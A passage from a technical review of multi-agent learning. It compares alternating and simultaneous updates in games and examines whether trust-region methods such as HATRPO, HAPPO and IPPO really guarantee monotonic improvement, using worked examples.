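and the squared distance is multiplied by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, as Gidel and colleagues showed. With η = 0.1, it falls to 37% of its starting value in 100 rounds, where ordinary simultaneous steps would have raised it to 270%. The trial step supplies the missing inward push, because each player responds to where the opponent is heading.

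Extragradient needs two slope computations for every update. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent saves one of them by reusing the slope from the previous round. Each player steps along twice the current slope minus the previous one, so it assumes that its slope will go on changing as it just did. In *xy* the update for *x* is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta\, y_t + \eta\, y_{t-1}$$

Earlier work cited by Nan and colleagues shows that in finite zero-sum games, the current policies of optimistic learners converge to an equilibrium, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round. Matching pennies shows that plain alternating play has no such guarantee. Another remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other, but its guarantees are for simultaneous learners.

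An alternating player sees its opponent's new policy, while an optimistic player guesses it. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) tested whether alternation is equivalent to optimism with a perfect guess. They studied regret matching, the family of learning rules behind the strongest poker programs. For each action, a regret-matching player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always playing that action. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

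Li and Huang let the second player use the first player's new policy in two ways. In the alternating version, the player added what it learned to its running totals, while in the optimistic version it used the same information for one forecast and then discarded it. On a family of games with two actions each, the alternating version's final gap was 5 to 154 times smaller than the optimistic version's, with a median of 29. Keeping a lasting record of the new policy therefore added to the benefit of seeing it.

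### The learning rule decides

Turn-taking has been standard in poker programs for a decade, including Cepheus, which nearly solved one two-player form of Texas hold'em, and Libratus, which beat top professionals at another. Li and Huang put the usual speed-up at one to two orders of magnitude. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note that the best-performing alternating variant of regret matching still has no general convergence proof, although Obscuro, the first superhuman program for a chess variant with hidden pieces, relies on it.

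Nguyen and colleagues studied a close relative of that variant that gives the forecast half its usual weight. They proved that, under alternating updates, its current policies converge to a single equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. They also found a game in which the same rule, from the same starting point, never approaches equilibrium if the players update simultaneously. In that game, the schedule alone determines whether the final policy is good, whereas gradient steps in matching pennies fail under both schedules.

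Other learning rules depart from this pattern in both directions, so the effect of taking turns can't be predicted from the game alone. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) shows that the current policies converge under either schedule in a variant designed so that the overall size of the running totals never shrinks. In fictitious play, taking turns does much less for speed. Li and Huang cite a proof that in matching pennies, alternation alone leaves a player's total regret growing at least as fast as √*T* from almost every starting point, whereas optimism keeps it bounded.

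### More players and mixed goals

With three players, taking turns may not stop the spiral. Suppose three players in a ring control the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and receive payoffs of −*xy*, −*yz* and −*zx*, so each wants its number to have the opposite sign to its neighbour's. The players are at an equilibrium when all three numbers are zero. With gradient steps of η = 0.1, their distance from this equilibrium eventually grows by about 5% per round, whether they update simultaneously or one after another. Unlike in the *xy* game, the outward motion doesn't come from the size of the steps, so changing when each player takes its step can't remove it.

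The positive results need extra structure. Optimistic and extragradient methods have last-iterate guarantees in monotone games, which can have many players. In a monotone game, if all players follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, the paths from any two starting points never move further apart. Two-player zero-sum matrix games are monotone, but the ring game is not.

For games with arbitrary goals, the available guarantees are for a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. Li and Huang report a 2026 result that a learning rule adapted to alternating play approaches such an equilibrium on average at a rate of 1/*T* over *T* rounds. They also report that a simultaneous optimistic method keeps every player's regret bounded with any number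 of players.

Reaching an equilibrium is also less reassuring when goals are mixed. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures the best payoff a player can guarantee itself, but in the prisoner's dilemma, simultaneous and sequential updates both lead to mutual defection.

### From payoff tables to neural networks

Almost all of these theorems assume that players know their exact slopes and that the payoff has a simple shape. In a matrix game, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. When a neural network produces those probabilities, the payoff is no longer linear, or even convex, in the network's weights, and the slopes are estimated from noisy samples. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover sampled slopes.

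The closest tests with neural networks use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues trained GANs on a standard set of small photographs, using both simultaneous and alternating updates. With plain gradient steps, alternating training was faster and produced better images. With an adaptive optimiser, both schedules reached similar quality, but alternating training needed far fewer iterations. Adding optimism helped only the simultaneous runs, which suggests that the benefits of optimism and alternation overlap for gradient learners, even though Li and Huang could separate them for regret matching.

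Feng and colleagues used a different network and optimiser and also got better images from alternating training than from simultaneous training. On the simpler task of generating handwritten digits, some of their simultaneous runs failed. Two groups have now found this advantage, which is decent evidence that it holds under noise and awkward payoffs. But image quality doesn't measure the distance from an equilibrium. A GAN's generator also receives its gradient directly through the other network, whereas an agent learning a policy has to estimate its gradient from the rewards in a rollout.

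When the game is given as a payoff table, the second player can compute its slope against the first player's new policy without playing any more games. With neural-network policies, it needs either a fresh rollout or a correction to the old one. A fair comparison would therefore count games played as well as rounds of updating, but the convergence rates above are measured only in rounds.

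## What does sequential updating guarantee for a team with one goal?

In theory, sequential updates guarantee a team with one goal monotonic improvement, meaning that its shared return never falls from one round to the next, if the agents know exactly how good each joint action is under their old joint policy. The first proof was for planning problems, where each agent can pick its best action in every state. Heterogeneous-agent trust-region learning (HATRL) later extended the idea to agents that change their policies in small steps. Two widely used algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, approximate HATRL.

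### Improving one agent at a time

Policy iteration is a classic planning method that repeats two steps. It evaluates the current joint policy π by computing $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking joint action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on, and then switches to the joint action with the highest value in every state. Comparing all the joint actions soon becomes impractical as a team grows. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state.

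Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the second step with a series of individual choices. The first agent picks its best action in every state, assuming that the others keep their old policies. The second agent then picks its best action given the first agent's new policy and the remaining agents' old ones, and so on. The ten agents now compare 50 options per state in total. With only one state, the agents take turns choosing best replies, as in the climbing game.

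To see why the return can't fall, take two agents with deterministic policies. Let $a^1$ and $a^2$ be their old actions in state *s*, and $b^1$ and $b^2$ their new ones. Then

$$Q_\pi(s, b^1, b^2) \;\ge\; Q_\pi(s, b^1, a^2) \;\ge\; Q_\pi(s, a^1, a^2)$$

The first inequality holds because agent 2 could have kept $a^2$, and the second because agent 1 could have kept $a^1$. Following the new joint policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as following the old one throughout. This is true from every state, so the same comparison applies at every later step. So the new joint policy is at least as good as the old one from any starting state, however much the policies have changed.

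Bertsekas also proved that the process stops after finitely many rounds, as long as each agent keeps its old action whenever it ties for best. It stops at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, which for a team is a Nash equilibrium. The result still holds if each agent switches to any better action, not necessarily the best one, whenever a better action exists.

Wang and colleagues class this method with those that collect fresh data for each agent. That is true of the simulation-based version, in which each agent in turn simulates the results of its options with the earlier agents' new choices already in place. The exact version needs to evaluate the old joint policy only once per round and can use the result for all the agents. In sample computations with "spiders" chasing a fly on a grid, choosing moves one spider at a time worked about as well as searching all joint moves.

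*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HATRL, contrasts it with Bertsekas's policy iteration, which it describes as needing a fixed order of updates and artificial in-between states. In fact, Bertsekas's method works on the original states and allows the order to change from round to round. The more important difference is that his method requires accurate values in every state and the freedom to change the policy in one state without changing it in others. An agent whose policy is a neural network usually has neither. HATRL instead uses averages over the states the team visits and penalises large policy changes.

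### Splitting the joint advantage

HATRL rests on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one part for each agent. Put the agents in any order. Let $Q^{1:m}(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ be the expected return when the first *m* agents take the given actions in state *s*, the others act according to their old policies, and the whole team follows its old joint policy afterwards. If no actions are given, this is the old joint policy's average return from that state, $V(s)$. Agent *m*'s advantage, given the actions of the agents before it, is

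$$A^m(s, a^1, \dots, a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a^1, \dots, a^m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a^1, \dots, a^{m-1})$$

It measures how much better agent *m*'s action is than its old policy's average, once the earlier agents' actions are known. The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma states that these advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action:

$$A(s, a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$$

The proof is a telescoping sum. With three agents, it reads

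$$(Q^{1} - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^{1}) + (Q^{1:3} - Q^{1:2}) = Q^{1:3} - V$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the full joint action minus the average value of the state, which is the definition of the joint advantage.

We can check this quickly with the earlier game, in which two agents want to choose different actions. Each agent again starts by choosing action 0 with probability 0.7, for an average return of 0.75. Agent 1 averages a return of 0.6 from action 0 and 1.1 from action 1, so the two actions' advantages are −0.15 and +0.35.

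| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Reward | Agent 1's advantage | Agent 2's advantage, given agent 1's action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.15 | +1.40 | +1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.35 | +0.90 | +1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.35 | −2.10 | −1.75 |

In every row, the sum equals the reward minus 0.75.

The lemma makes no assumption about the structure of the game, whereas several earlier methods require the team's value function to break down into separate functions for each agent. However, the way it splits the total between agents depends on their order, so it doesn't measure how much credit each agent deserves. If agent 2 comes first in the second row, its action 1 is worth +0.35 and agent 1's action 0 is worth +0.90, although the total is still +1.25.

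### A lower bound for the whole team

The lemma turns the single-agent trust-region bound into one for teams. Let $L^m$ be agent *m*'s average advantage when it and the agents before it use their new policies, added up with discounting over the states that the old joint policy visits. Let $D^m$ be the KL divergence between agent *m*'s old and new policies in the state where it is largest. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(L^m - C\,D^m\right), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

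where $A_{\max}$ now refers to the joint advantage.

This follows from treating the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions and applying the single-agent bound in the form where the KL divergence replaces α². The lemma splits the surrogate into one part per agent, and the penalty splits as well. Since the agents act independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between the old and new joint policies in any state is therefore the sum of the agents' own divergences. The constant *C* depends on team size only through $A_{\max}$.

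The inequality holds for any new joint policy, including one produced by a simultaneous update or chosen at random. But it guarantees an improvement only if the sum on the right is positive.

In a game that the agents play only once, γ is effectively zero, so *C* is zero and the bound is exact. If both agents in the table switch to action 1 simultaneously, the two terms are +0.35 and −2.10. They add up to −1.75, which is the change in return from 0.75 to −1. If agent 2 updates after agent 1, it can choose action 0 instead. The terms are then +0.35 and +0.90, and the return rises from 0.75 to 2.

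Taking turns lets each agent evaluate its own term before committing to a new policy. Agent *m*'s term depends on the new policies of the agents before it, which are already known, and not on those of the agents after it. The agent can also always make its term zero by keeping its old policy. Its KL divergence is then zero, and so is $L^m$, because an agent's old policy has an average advantage of zero whatever the earlier agents do. In the table, if agent 1 has switched to action 1 and agent 2 keeps its old policy, agent 2's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 2.10 = 0. If an agent picks the available policy with the highest term, that term is therefore never negative.

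In a simultaneous update, agent 2 maximises its advantage against agent 1's old policy, which isn't the quantity that appears in the bound.

### The idealised algorithm and its two theorems

HATRL's idealised algorithm repeats the following steps in each round:

1. Compute the advantage of every joint action in every state under the current joint policy.
2. Find the largest advantage and use it to calculate *C*.
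3. Put the agents in a random order.
4. Let each agent in turn choose the policy that maximises $L^m - C\,D^m$, given the new policies of the agents before it.

By the first theorem, the return never falls from one round to the next. Each agent's term is at least zero, so their sum, which is a lower bound on the change in return, is also at least zero. This holds for any order of the agents.

As with a single agent, the steps are tiny. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the first agent to update currently picks each of two actions half the time, one with an advantage of $+A_{\max}$ in every state and the other with $-A_{\max}$. Even with such a clear choice, the agent maximises its term by shifting only about 0.13 percentage points of probability to the better action.

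The guarantee is that the team's return will be no lower after a round of updates than before it. This holds even if the round stops partway, because agents that have not yet updated contribute zero to the bound. But the return can still drop from one agent's update to the next. Each agent uses advantages computed for the old joint policy, even though earlier agents have already changed what the team will do in later states. Wang and colleagues point out that an update may therefore undo part of what the earlier agents gained.

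A2PO re-estimates the advantages for each agent by reweighting the old data. It has a bound for each update, which includes a term for the error in the re-estimated advantages. This term remains even when the agent's policy does not change, so an update is guaranteed to help only if its gain exceeds the error.

The second theorem shows that every limit point of the algorithm is a Nash equilibrium if every order of the agents has a fixed positive probability in each round. A limit point is a joint policy that the sequence of joint policies keeps coming back to, ever more closely. The theorem allows for several limit points, so it doesn't rule out policies that keep moving between equilibria with the same return.

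In the proof, the return must converge because it never falls and has an upper limit. Suppose that at some limit point one agent could still make its term positive by updating first. That agent has a positive probability of going first in every round, so it would keep raising the return by at least some fixed positive amount on average, which contradicts the convergence. Therefore, no agent can make its term positive by updating first at a limit point.

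Even without the penalty, no agent could gain by changing its policy alone. For a small change in the policy, the gain in $L^m$ is proportional to the size of the change, while the penalty is roughly proportional to its square. If an agent could gain anything by changing its policy in some state, a small enough step would gain more than the penalty. Since no such step exists, each agent's policy is already a best response to the others. The joint policy may still not be the best one for the team, which depends partly on the order of updates.

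### What the proofs assume

Both theorems require all agents to share the same reward. In a game with mixed goals, the decomposition lemma would still hold for any one agent's return, but a later agent could raise its own return by lowering an earlier agent's. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, stress that monotonic improvement also depends on calculating the expected advantage exactly, whereas practical programs estimate it from samples.

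The guarantee holds only if each agent sees the full state. Zhong and colleagues assume this because finding optimal policies for a team whose members see only parts of the state can take more than exponential time. In their programs, however, many agents act on partial observations, sometimes with a network that remembers earlier ones.

The penalty uses the largest KL divergence over all states, so a large policy change in one state counts in full even if the agents rarely visit that state. Each agent also needs its own policy. With parameter sharing, where several agents use one neural network, updating one agent's policy changes the others too, so the algorithm can't hold them fixed. HATRL therefore gives each agent its own network. This also lets the agents have different sets of actions, which is what "heterogeneous" in its name refers to.

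The equilibrium theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also requires every policy to give every action at least some small probability η. It therefore guarantees only that no agent can gain by switching to another policy that meets this minimum.

### HATRPO

The idealised algorithm is impractical for large problems because it must check every state and every joint action. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) keeps the sequential updates but, like TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the average KL divergence over visited states. Each agent maximises an estimate of $L^m$ within that limit.

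To do so, it treats the objective as a straight line and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve near the old policy. Let *g* be the slope of the objective in the network's parameters θ, and let *H* be the matrix that describes the curvature of the average KL divergence. The update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g$$

The square root makes the step as long as the limit allows. The factor β starts at 1, and the algorithm shrinks it until the estimated objective improves enough. In the two-number game, *H* is 1, so with exact slopes and δ = 0.5 this rule produces the sequential update shown earlier.

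In the published experiments, δ was 0.06 for battles in the video game StarCraft II and between 0.0001 and 0.001 for simulated robots. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 is about 30 times what the idealised algorithm would produce in the two-action example above.

### The factor M

Because the rollout predates the earlier agents' new policies, HATRPO reweights the data. For each sampled joint action, it multiplies the estimated joint advantage $\hat{A}$ by the probability ratios of all the agents that have already updated:

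$$M^m = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{\pi^j_{\text{new}}(a^j \mid s)}{\pi^j_{\text{old}}(a^j \mid s)}\right)\hat{A}(s,a)$$

The first agent uses the joint advantage as it is. After each update, the algorithm multiplies *M* by that agent's ratio and passes the result to the next agent. This weights experience by how much more or less likely it has become under the new policies. If the joint advantages are exact, averaging $(r^m - 1)M^m$ over the old policy's actions gives agent *m*'s average advantage exactly, where $r^m$ is agent *m*'s probability ratio. The team needs only one critic because every agent starts from the same estimate of the joint advantage.

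The product becomes very noisy when many agents have already updated, so Le and Ta cap it at 1. They proved a convergence rate, which the original theorems lack, for an idealised version of this method that uses exact advantages. If a joint policy is picked at random from the first *K* rounds, the bound on how much any agent could gain by changing its policy alone is proportional to 1/√*K*, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

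### HAPPO

HAPPO, or heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation, is a cheaper alternative that doesn't need the matrix *H*. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as a first-order approximation of HATRPO's objective. Each agent maximises the clipped objective from PPO, with *M* in place of the advantage:

$$\min\big(r^m M^m,\ \text{clip}(r^m,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,M^m\big)$$

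The game that rewards the agents for choosing different actions shows the effect of *M*. Suppose both agents use the clipped objective with ε = 0.2 and exact averages. Agent 1 always updates first in the sequential version. In the simultaneous version, both agents use the plain joint advantage, as in MAPPO with separate networks.

| Round | Simultaneous: probability of action 1 (agent 1, agent 2) | Return | Sequential: probability of action 1 (agent 1, agent 2) | Return |
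|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300, 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.300, 0.300 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.360, 0.360 | 0.792 | 0.360, 0.360 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.432, 0.432 | 0.795 | 0.432, 0.288 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.346, 0.346 | 0.785 | 0.518, 0.230 | 0.900 |

In the first round, agent 1 raises its probability of action 1 from 0.30 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.2. Agent 2 therefore gives 20% more weight to experience in which agent 1 chose action 1. This lowers agent 2's average advantage for action 1 from 0.35 to 0.17, but action 1 is still its better option, so simultaneous and sequential updates give the same result in this round.

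In the second round, agent 1's probability of action 1 passes 0.4, above which agent 2 does better with action 0. The reweighted data reflect this, so agent 2 reverses direction and shifts towards action 0. From then on, the agents specialise, and their return climbs towards 2. The agents that update simultaneously start identical and receive identical updates, so without random noise their probabilities stay equal and their return cannot exceed 0.8.

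### Which guarantee belongs to which algorithm

The abstract of *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes monotonic improvement to HATRPO and HAPPO, but both of the paper's theorems are about the idealised algorithm. Zhong and colleagues likewise introduce HATRPO and HAPPO as "tractable approximations", but then use an extension of mirror learning to teams to prove that both improve monotonically and converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

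This second proof doesn't use the constant *C*. It allows each agent to maximise its average advantage minus any "drift", a penalty that is never negative and has zero value and slope at the old policy. It also allows a limit on how far the policy may move. HATRPO uses no drift and limits the average KL divergence. HAPPO has no such limit, but its clipped objective equals the plain surrogate minus a penalty that is zero while the probability ratio stays within the clipping range, so the penalty counts as a drift.

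The argument is then similar to Bertsekas's. Suppose an agent can set its policy in each state separately and finds the exact maximum. Its new policy can't have a negative average advantage in any state, because keeping the old policy there would have given a higher total. If every agent's term is at least zero in every state, the return can't fall, however large the steps. The guarantee relies on exact values and exact maximisation, so the proof also covers HAA2C, an algorithm from the same paper that doesn't limit the size of the update.

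In practice, Zhong and colleagues approximate the maximisation with a few gradient steps on sampled data. Changing a neural network's policy in one state also usually changes it in others. The proof therefore applies to HATRPO and HAPPO as mathematical procedures, not to the programs people run.

| | Return never falls over a round | Limit points are Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised HATRL algorithm | Proved with the joint bound | Proved for random update orders |
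| HATRPO and HAPPO with exact advantages, exact maximisation and full state | Proved with mirror learning | Proved for random update orders |
| HATRPO and HAPPO with neural networks and sampled data | No proof | No proof |

Later papers don't always limit the improvement guarantee to exact updates. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025), for example, describes HATRPO as preserving monotonic improvement for the joint policy without that qualification.

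## Can agents that update simultaneously have a guarantee too?

Agents with a shared return can update simultaneously and still have a guarantee that the return won't fall, provided their steps are small enough. Simultaneous updates are attractive because no agent has to wait for the others or find out what they changed. But it is hard to know how small the steps must be. Two published guarantees for PPO-style algorithms permit no step at all, although a usable guarantee follows from the HATRL bound.

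### Small steps on a shared return

Each agent's gradient gives the rate at which the shared return *J* changes with each of that agent's policy parameters. Concatenated, the agents' gradients form the gradient of *J* with respect to all the parameters. If every agent computes its gradient at the old joint policy and moves by η times that gradient, the team takes one ordinary gradient step on *J*.

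Such a step raises *J* if the slope doesn't change too much along the way. Suppose that moving the joint policy by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \eta\left(1-\tfrac{\beta\eta}{2}\right)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

so any η below 2/β improves the return, unless the gradient is already zero. In the two-number game, β is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.125η − 0.0625η², which is exactly the change in return found earlier. The cross term is still there, but β limits how much damage it can do.

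The argument fails for opponents. In the game *xy*, one player follows the gradient of −*xy* and the other follows the gradient of *xy*. Together, their updates aren't the gradient of any single function, so a small joint step isn't guaranteed to increase any shared objective.

### When the agents' rewards differ

The agents' rewards don't have to be identical. The game only needs a function Φ, called a potential, such that whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its return and Φ change by the same amount. A Markov game with such a function is called a Markov potential game. Each agent's gradient on its own return then equals its gradient on Φ, so agents that simultaneously follow their own gradients together perform gradient ascent on Φ, even if they don't know what Φ is.

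Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, turned this into a convergence proof for agents that store their policies as tables of probabilities. With *n* agents and at most *A* actions each, their step size is

$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A}$$

For two agents with five actions each and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a step size η of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The formula can't be right for very short-sighted agents, because it allows arbitrarily large steps as γ approaches 0. In the left-right game, which the agents play only once, exact gradient steps with η = 2 make them swap sides forever.

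With a valid step size, each round raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance that the joint policy moves. Because Φ has an upper limit, some round must eventually move the joint policy very little, and at that point no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε this way, grows like 1/ε². The theorem guarantees that some round within that number gets this close. It doesn't guarantee that every later round stays there or that the equilibrium is the best one.

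If the agents estimate their gradients from samples, the requirement grows like 1/ε⁶. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 1/ε⁵. With exact gradients, its bound on the number of rounds doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states.

Natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient using the matrix *H* from HATRPO, does even better. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the current policies converge to equilibrium for a small enough fixed step, but gives no rate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a bound on the order of 1/ε iterations with exact policy evaluation in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*. This matches the single-agent rate, but the bound also depends on how much better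 the best actions are than the rest.

A game can lack a potential even when none of its states contains a conflict by itself. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which agent A always earns 2 in the first state and agent B always earns 2 in the second. Their actions don't affect their immediate rewards, but the state changes whenever their actions differ. In the first state, A therefore wants their actions to match and B wants them to differ. The agents are in effect playing matching pennies over which state to be in, and the game has no potential.

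A rising potential can also leave every agent worse off. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A valid potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects and 3 when both do. Simultaneous gradient steps raise it steadily while both players' payoffs fall from 3 to 1. This guarantee amounts to monotonic improvement only for a team, where Φ is the shared return itself.

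### A common limit on everyone's changes

PPO-style algorithms take much larger steps than these. In MAPPO and IPPO (independent PPO), the agents update simultaneously, and each clips its own probability ratio. MAPPO uses a centralised critic, while IPPO's critics use only local information. In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023) try to explain why both algorithms work so well.

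Sun and colleagues start from the probability that an agent passes from one state to the next. This probability changes when the agent updates its own policy (the endogenous part) and when the other agents update theirs (the exogenous part, which single-agent theory doesn't have). They split up the exogenous part mathematically by replacing the old policies with the new ones one agent at a time, so that each replacement adds one agent's contribution to the total shift.

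Let α be the total change, meaning the average probability that each agent's update shifts between actions, added up over all *N* agents. Let ξ be the size of the largest advantage. Their theorem says that for every agent *k*,

$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where a tilde marks a new policy and $U_j$ is the gain that agent *k*'s surrogate objective credits to agent *j*'s change. They conclude that simultaneous learners keep the monotonic improvement guarantee as long as the team limits α, for instance by giving each agent 1/*N* of the permitted total. A policy whose probability ratios all stay between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε shifts at most ε of probability, so larger teams should use a narrower clipping range.

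The trouble is the size of the penalty. An agent that shifts a given amount of probability can gain at most 2ξ times that amount, so the $U_j$ add up to at most 2ξα. The expression in brackets is therefore at most

$$2\xi\alpha\left(1-\frac{N\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and it can be positive only if γ is below 1/(*N*+1). With two agents, that means below one third. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 198 times the largest possible gain, and smaller steps don't help because both shrink at the same rate. The next table sets ξ to 1 and compares the penalty with that of the single-agent bound, which shrinks with the square of the change.

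| Total change α | Largest possible gain | Single-agent penalty | Penalty in the new bound, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 3.96 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 39.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 3.96 |

Sun and colleagues write that directly maximising their lower bound guarantees monotonic improvement. At γ = 0.99 this holds only trivially, because leaving every policy unchanged maximises the bound.

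The penalty is linear because one line of the proof substitutes the constant ξ for a quantity that shrinks as the update gets smaller. Keeping that quantity would make the penalty quadratic, but it would not fix another problem in the proof, which is that $U_j$ applies agent *j*'s policy to agent *k*'s actions when *j* and *k* are different agents.

In the game that rewards different actions, suppose A plays 0 and B plays 1, for a payoff of 2. B then switches to 0, and the payoff falls to 0. The bound for A scores this switch as though A had switched from 1 to 0 while B stayed at 1, which would have raised the payoff from −1 to 2. Leaving discounting aside, a loss of 2 therefore enters the surrogate as a gain of 3.

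Other researchers have doubted the guarantee for more general reasons. In *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023), Luo, Jiang and Lu argue that when all agents update at once, the states they visit may change too much for the surrogate to stay accurate, and that very small steps would make learning much slower. The 2024 survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* still calls IPPO a heuristic.

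### A rival bound with the same weakness

Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, also found that IPPO lacked a rigorous explanation and proposed a bound of their own. Let $L^i$ be agent *i*'s surrogate gain if its partners keep their old policies, and $D^i$ the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{L^i}{N} - \tilde M\sqrt{D^i} - C D^i\right), \qquad \tilde M = \frac{2A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

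with the same *C* as in HATRL. The sum splits neatly, so each agent can maximise its own term without knowing anything about the others, and that is the basis for their claim of monotonic improvement.

But $L^i$ cannot exceed $\tilde M\sqrt{D^i}$, and the bound includes only 1/*N* of $L^i$. With two or more agents, each agent's term is therefore negative whenever its policy changes, whatever γ is, so the best choice is again to leave every policy unchanged.

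This follows from the derivation, which compares the team's surrogate with one agent's gain at a time and counts everything the other agents do as a possible loss, in proportion to the size of their changes. But the other agents are trying to raise the same return, and only the cross terms can cause a loss.

The practical algorithm, DPO, replaces the two constants with coefficients that adapt during training, and it does learn. Su and Lu report that it beat IPPO on most of their tasks and offer this as evidence for the theory. The result is evidence for the algorithm, but none of those updates would have met the theorem's conditions.

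### A bound that allows simultaneous steps

The HATRL bound can be adapted to do what Su and Lu wanted. It measures each agent's gain against the new policies of the agents before it. If every agent uses its partners' old policies instead, the error is a cross term for each pair of agents. Let $\alpha_i$ be the most probability that agent *i*'s update shifts in any state. The cross term for agents *i* and *j* is then at most

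$$\frac{4A_{\max}\,\alpha_i\alpha_j}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{2A_{\max}(\alpha_i^2+\alpha_j^2)}{1-\gamma}$$

Since $\alpha_i^2$ is at most half of $D^i$, and each agent belongs to *N* − 1 pairs, adding up the errors gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(L^i - \left[C + \frac{(N-1)A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right]D^i\right)$$

Each agent can maximise its own term without seeing the others' updates. As in HATRL, keeping the old policy makes the term zero, so the maximum is at least zero and the return can't fall. An agent that could gain by changing its policy alone can make its term positive with a small enough step.

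Updating simultaneously makes the penalty larger. At γ = 0.99, *C* is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$ and each additional agent adds 100 times $A_{\max}$, which raises the penalty by about 0.25% for two agents and 2.3% for ten. In tasks with a long horizon, worst-case theory therefore allows only tiny steps, of almost the same size, under either schedule. The schedules differ far more in games that the agents play once, because *C* is zero. Sequential learners can then take steps of any size, while simultaneous learners are still penalized for the cross terms. The new bound also requires everything that HATRL requires, including exact advantages and a separate policy for each agent.

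*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* uses a condition that doesn't limit step size. The return can't fall if the new joint policy uses only joint actions whose advantage under the old policy is zero or more. But agents that choose independently may not be able to meet this condition without an agreement. For example, if two agents choose between actions 0 and 1 and are rewarded for choosing differently, they meet it only if one always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, and a simultaneous update doesn't determine which agent plays which action. The paper calls strict enforcement intractable and approximates the condition on sampled experience.

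### Dividing the limit by the number of agents

The 1/*N* rule has some support besides the faulty theorem. Leonardos and colleagues' step size also shrinks like 1/*n*, and in some problems dividing the step is provably enough. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) uses an example that shows how. Three agents each get a noisy reading of a hidden number and multiply it by a weight. The team's error is the squared distance between the average of their three results and the hidden number.

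The best weight is about 0.86 for everyone. If all three start at 0 and switch to their best replies simultaneously, each weight goes to 2, then −0.67, 2.89 and −1.85, and its distance from 0.86 grows by a third each round. If they take turns, the weights converge. They also converge if all three update simultaneously but each moves only a third of the way to its best reply. From this starting point, the distance then shrinks to about 22% of its previous value each round.

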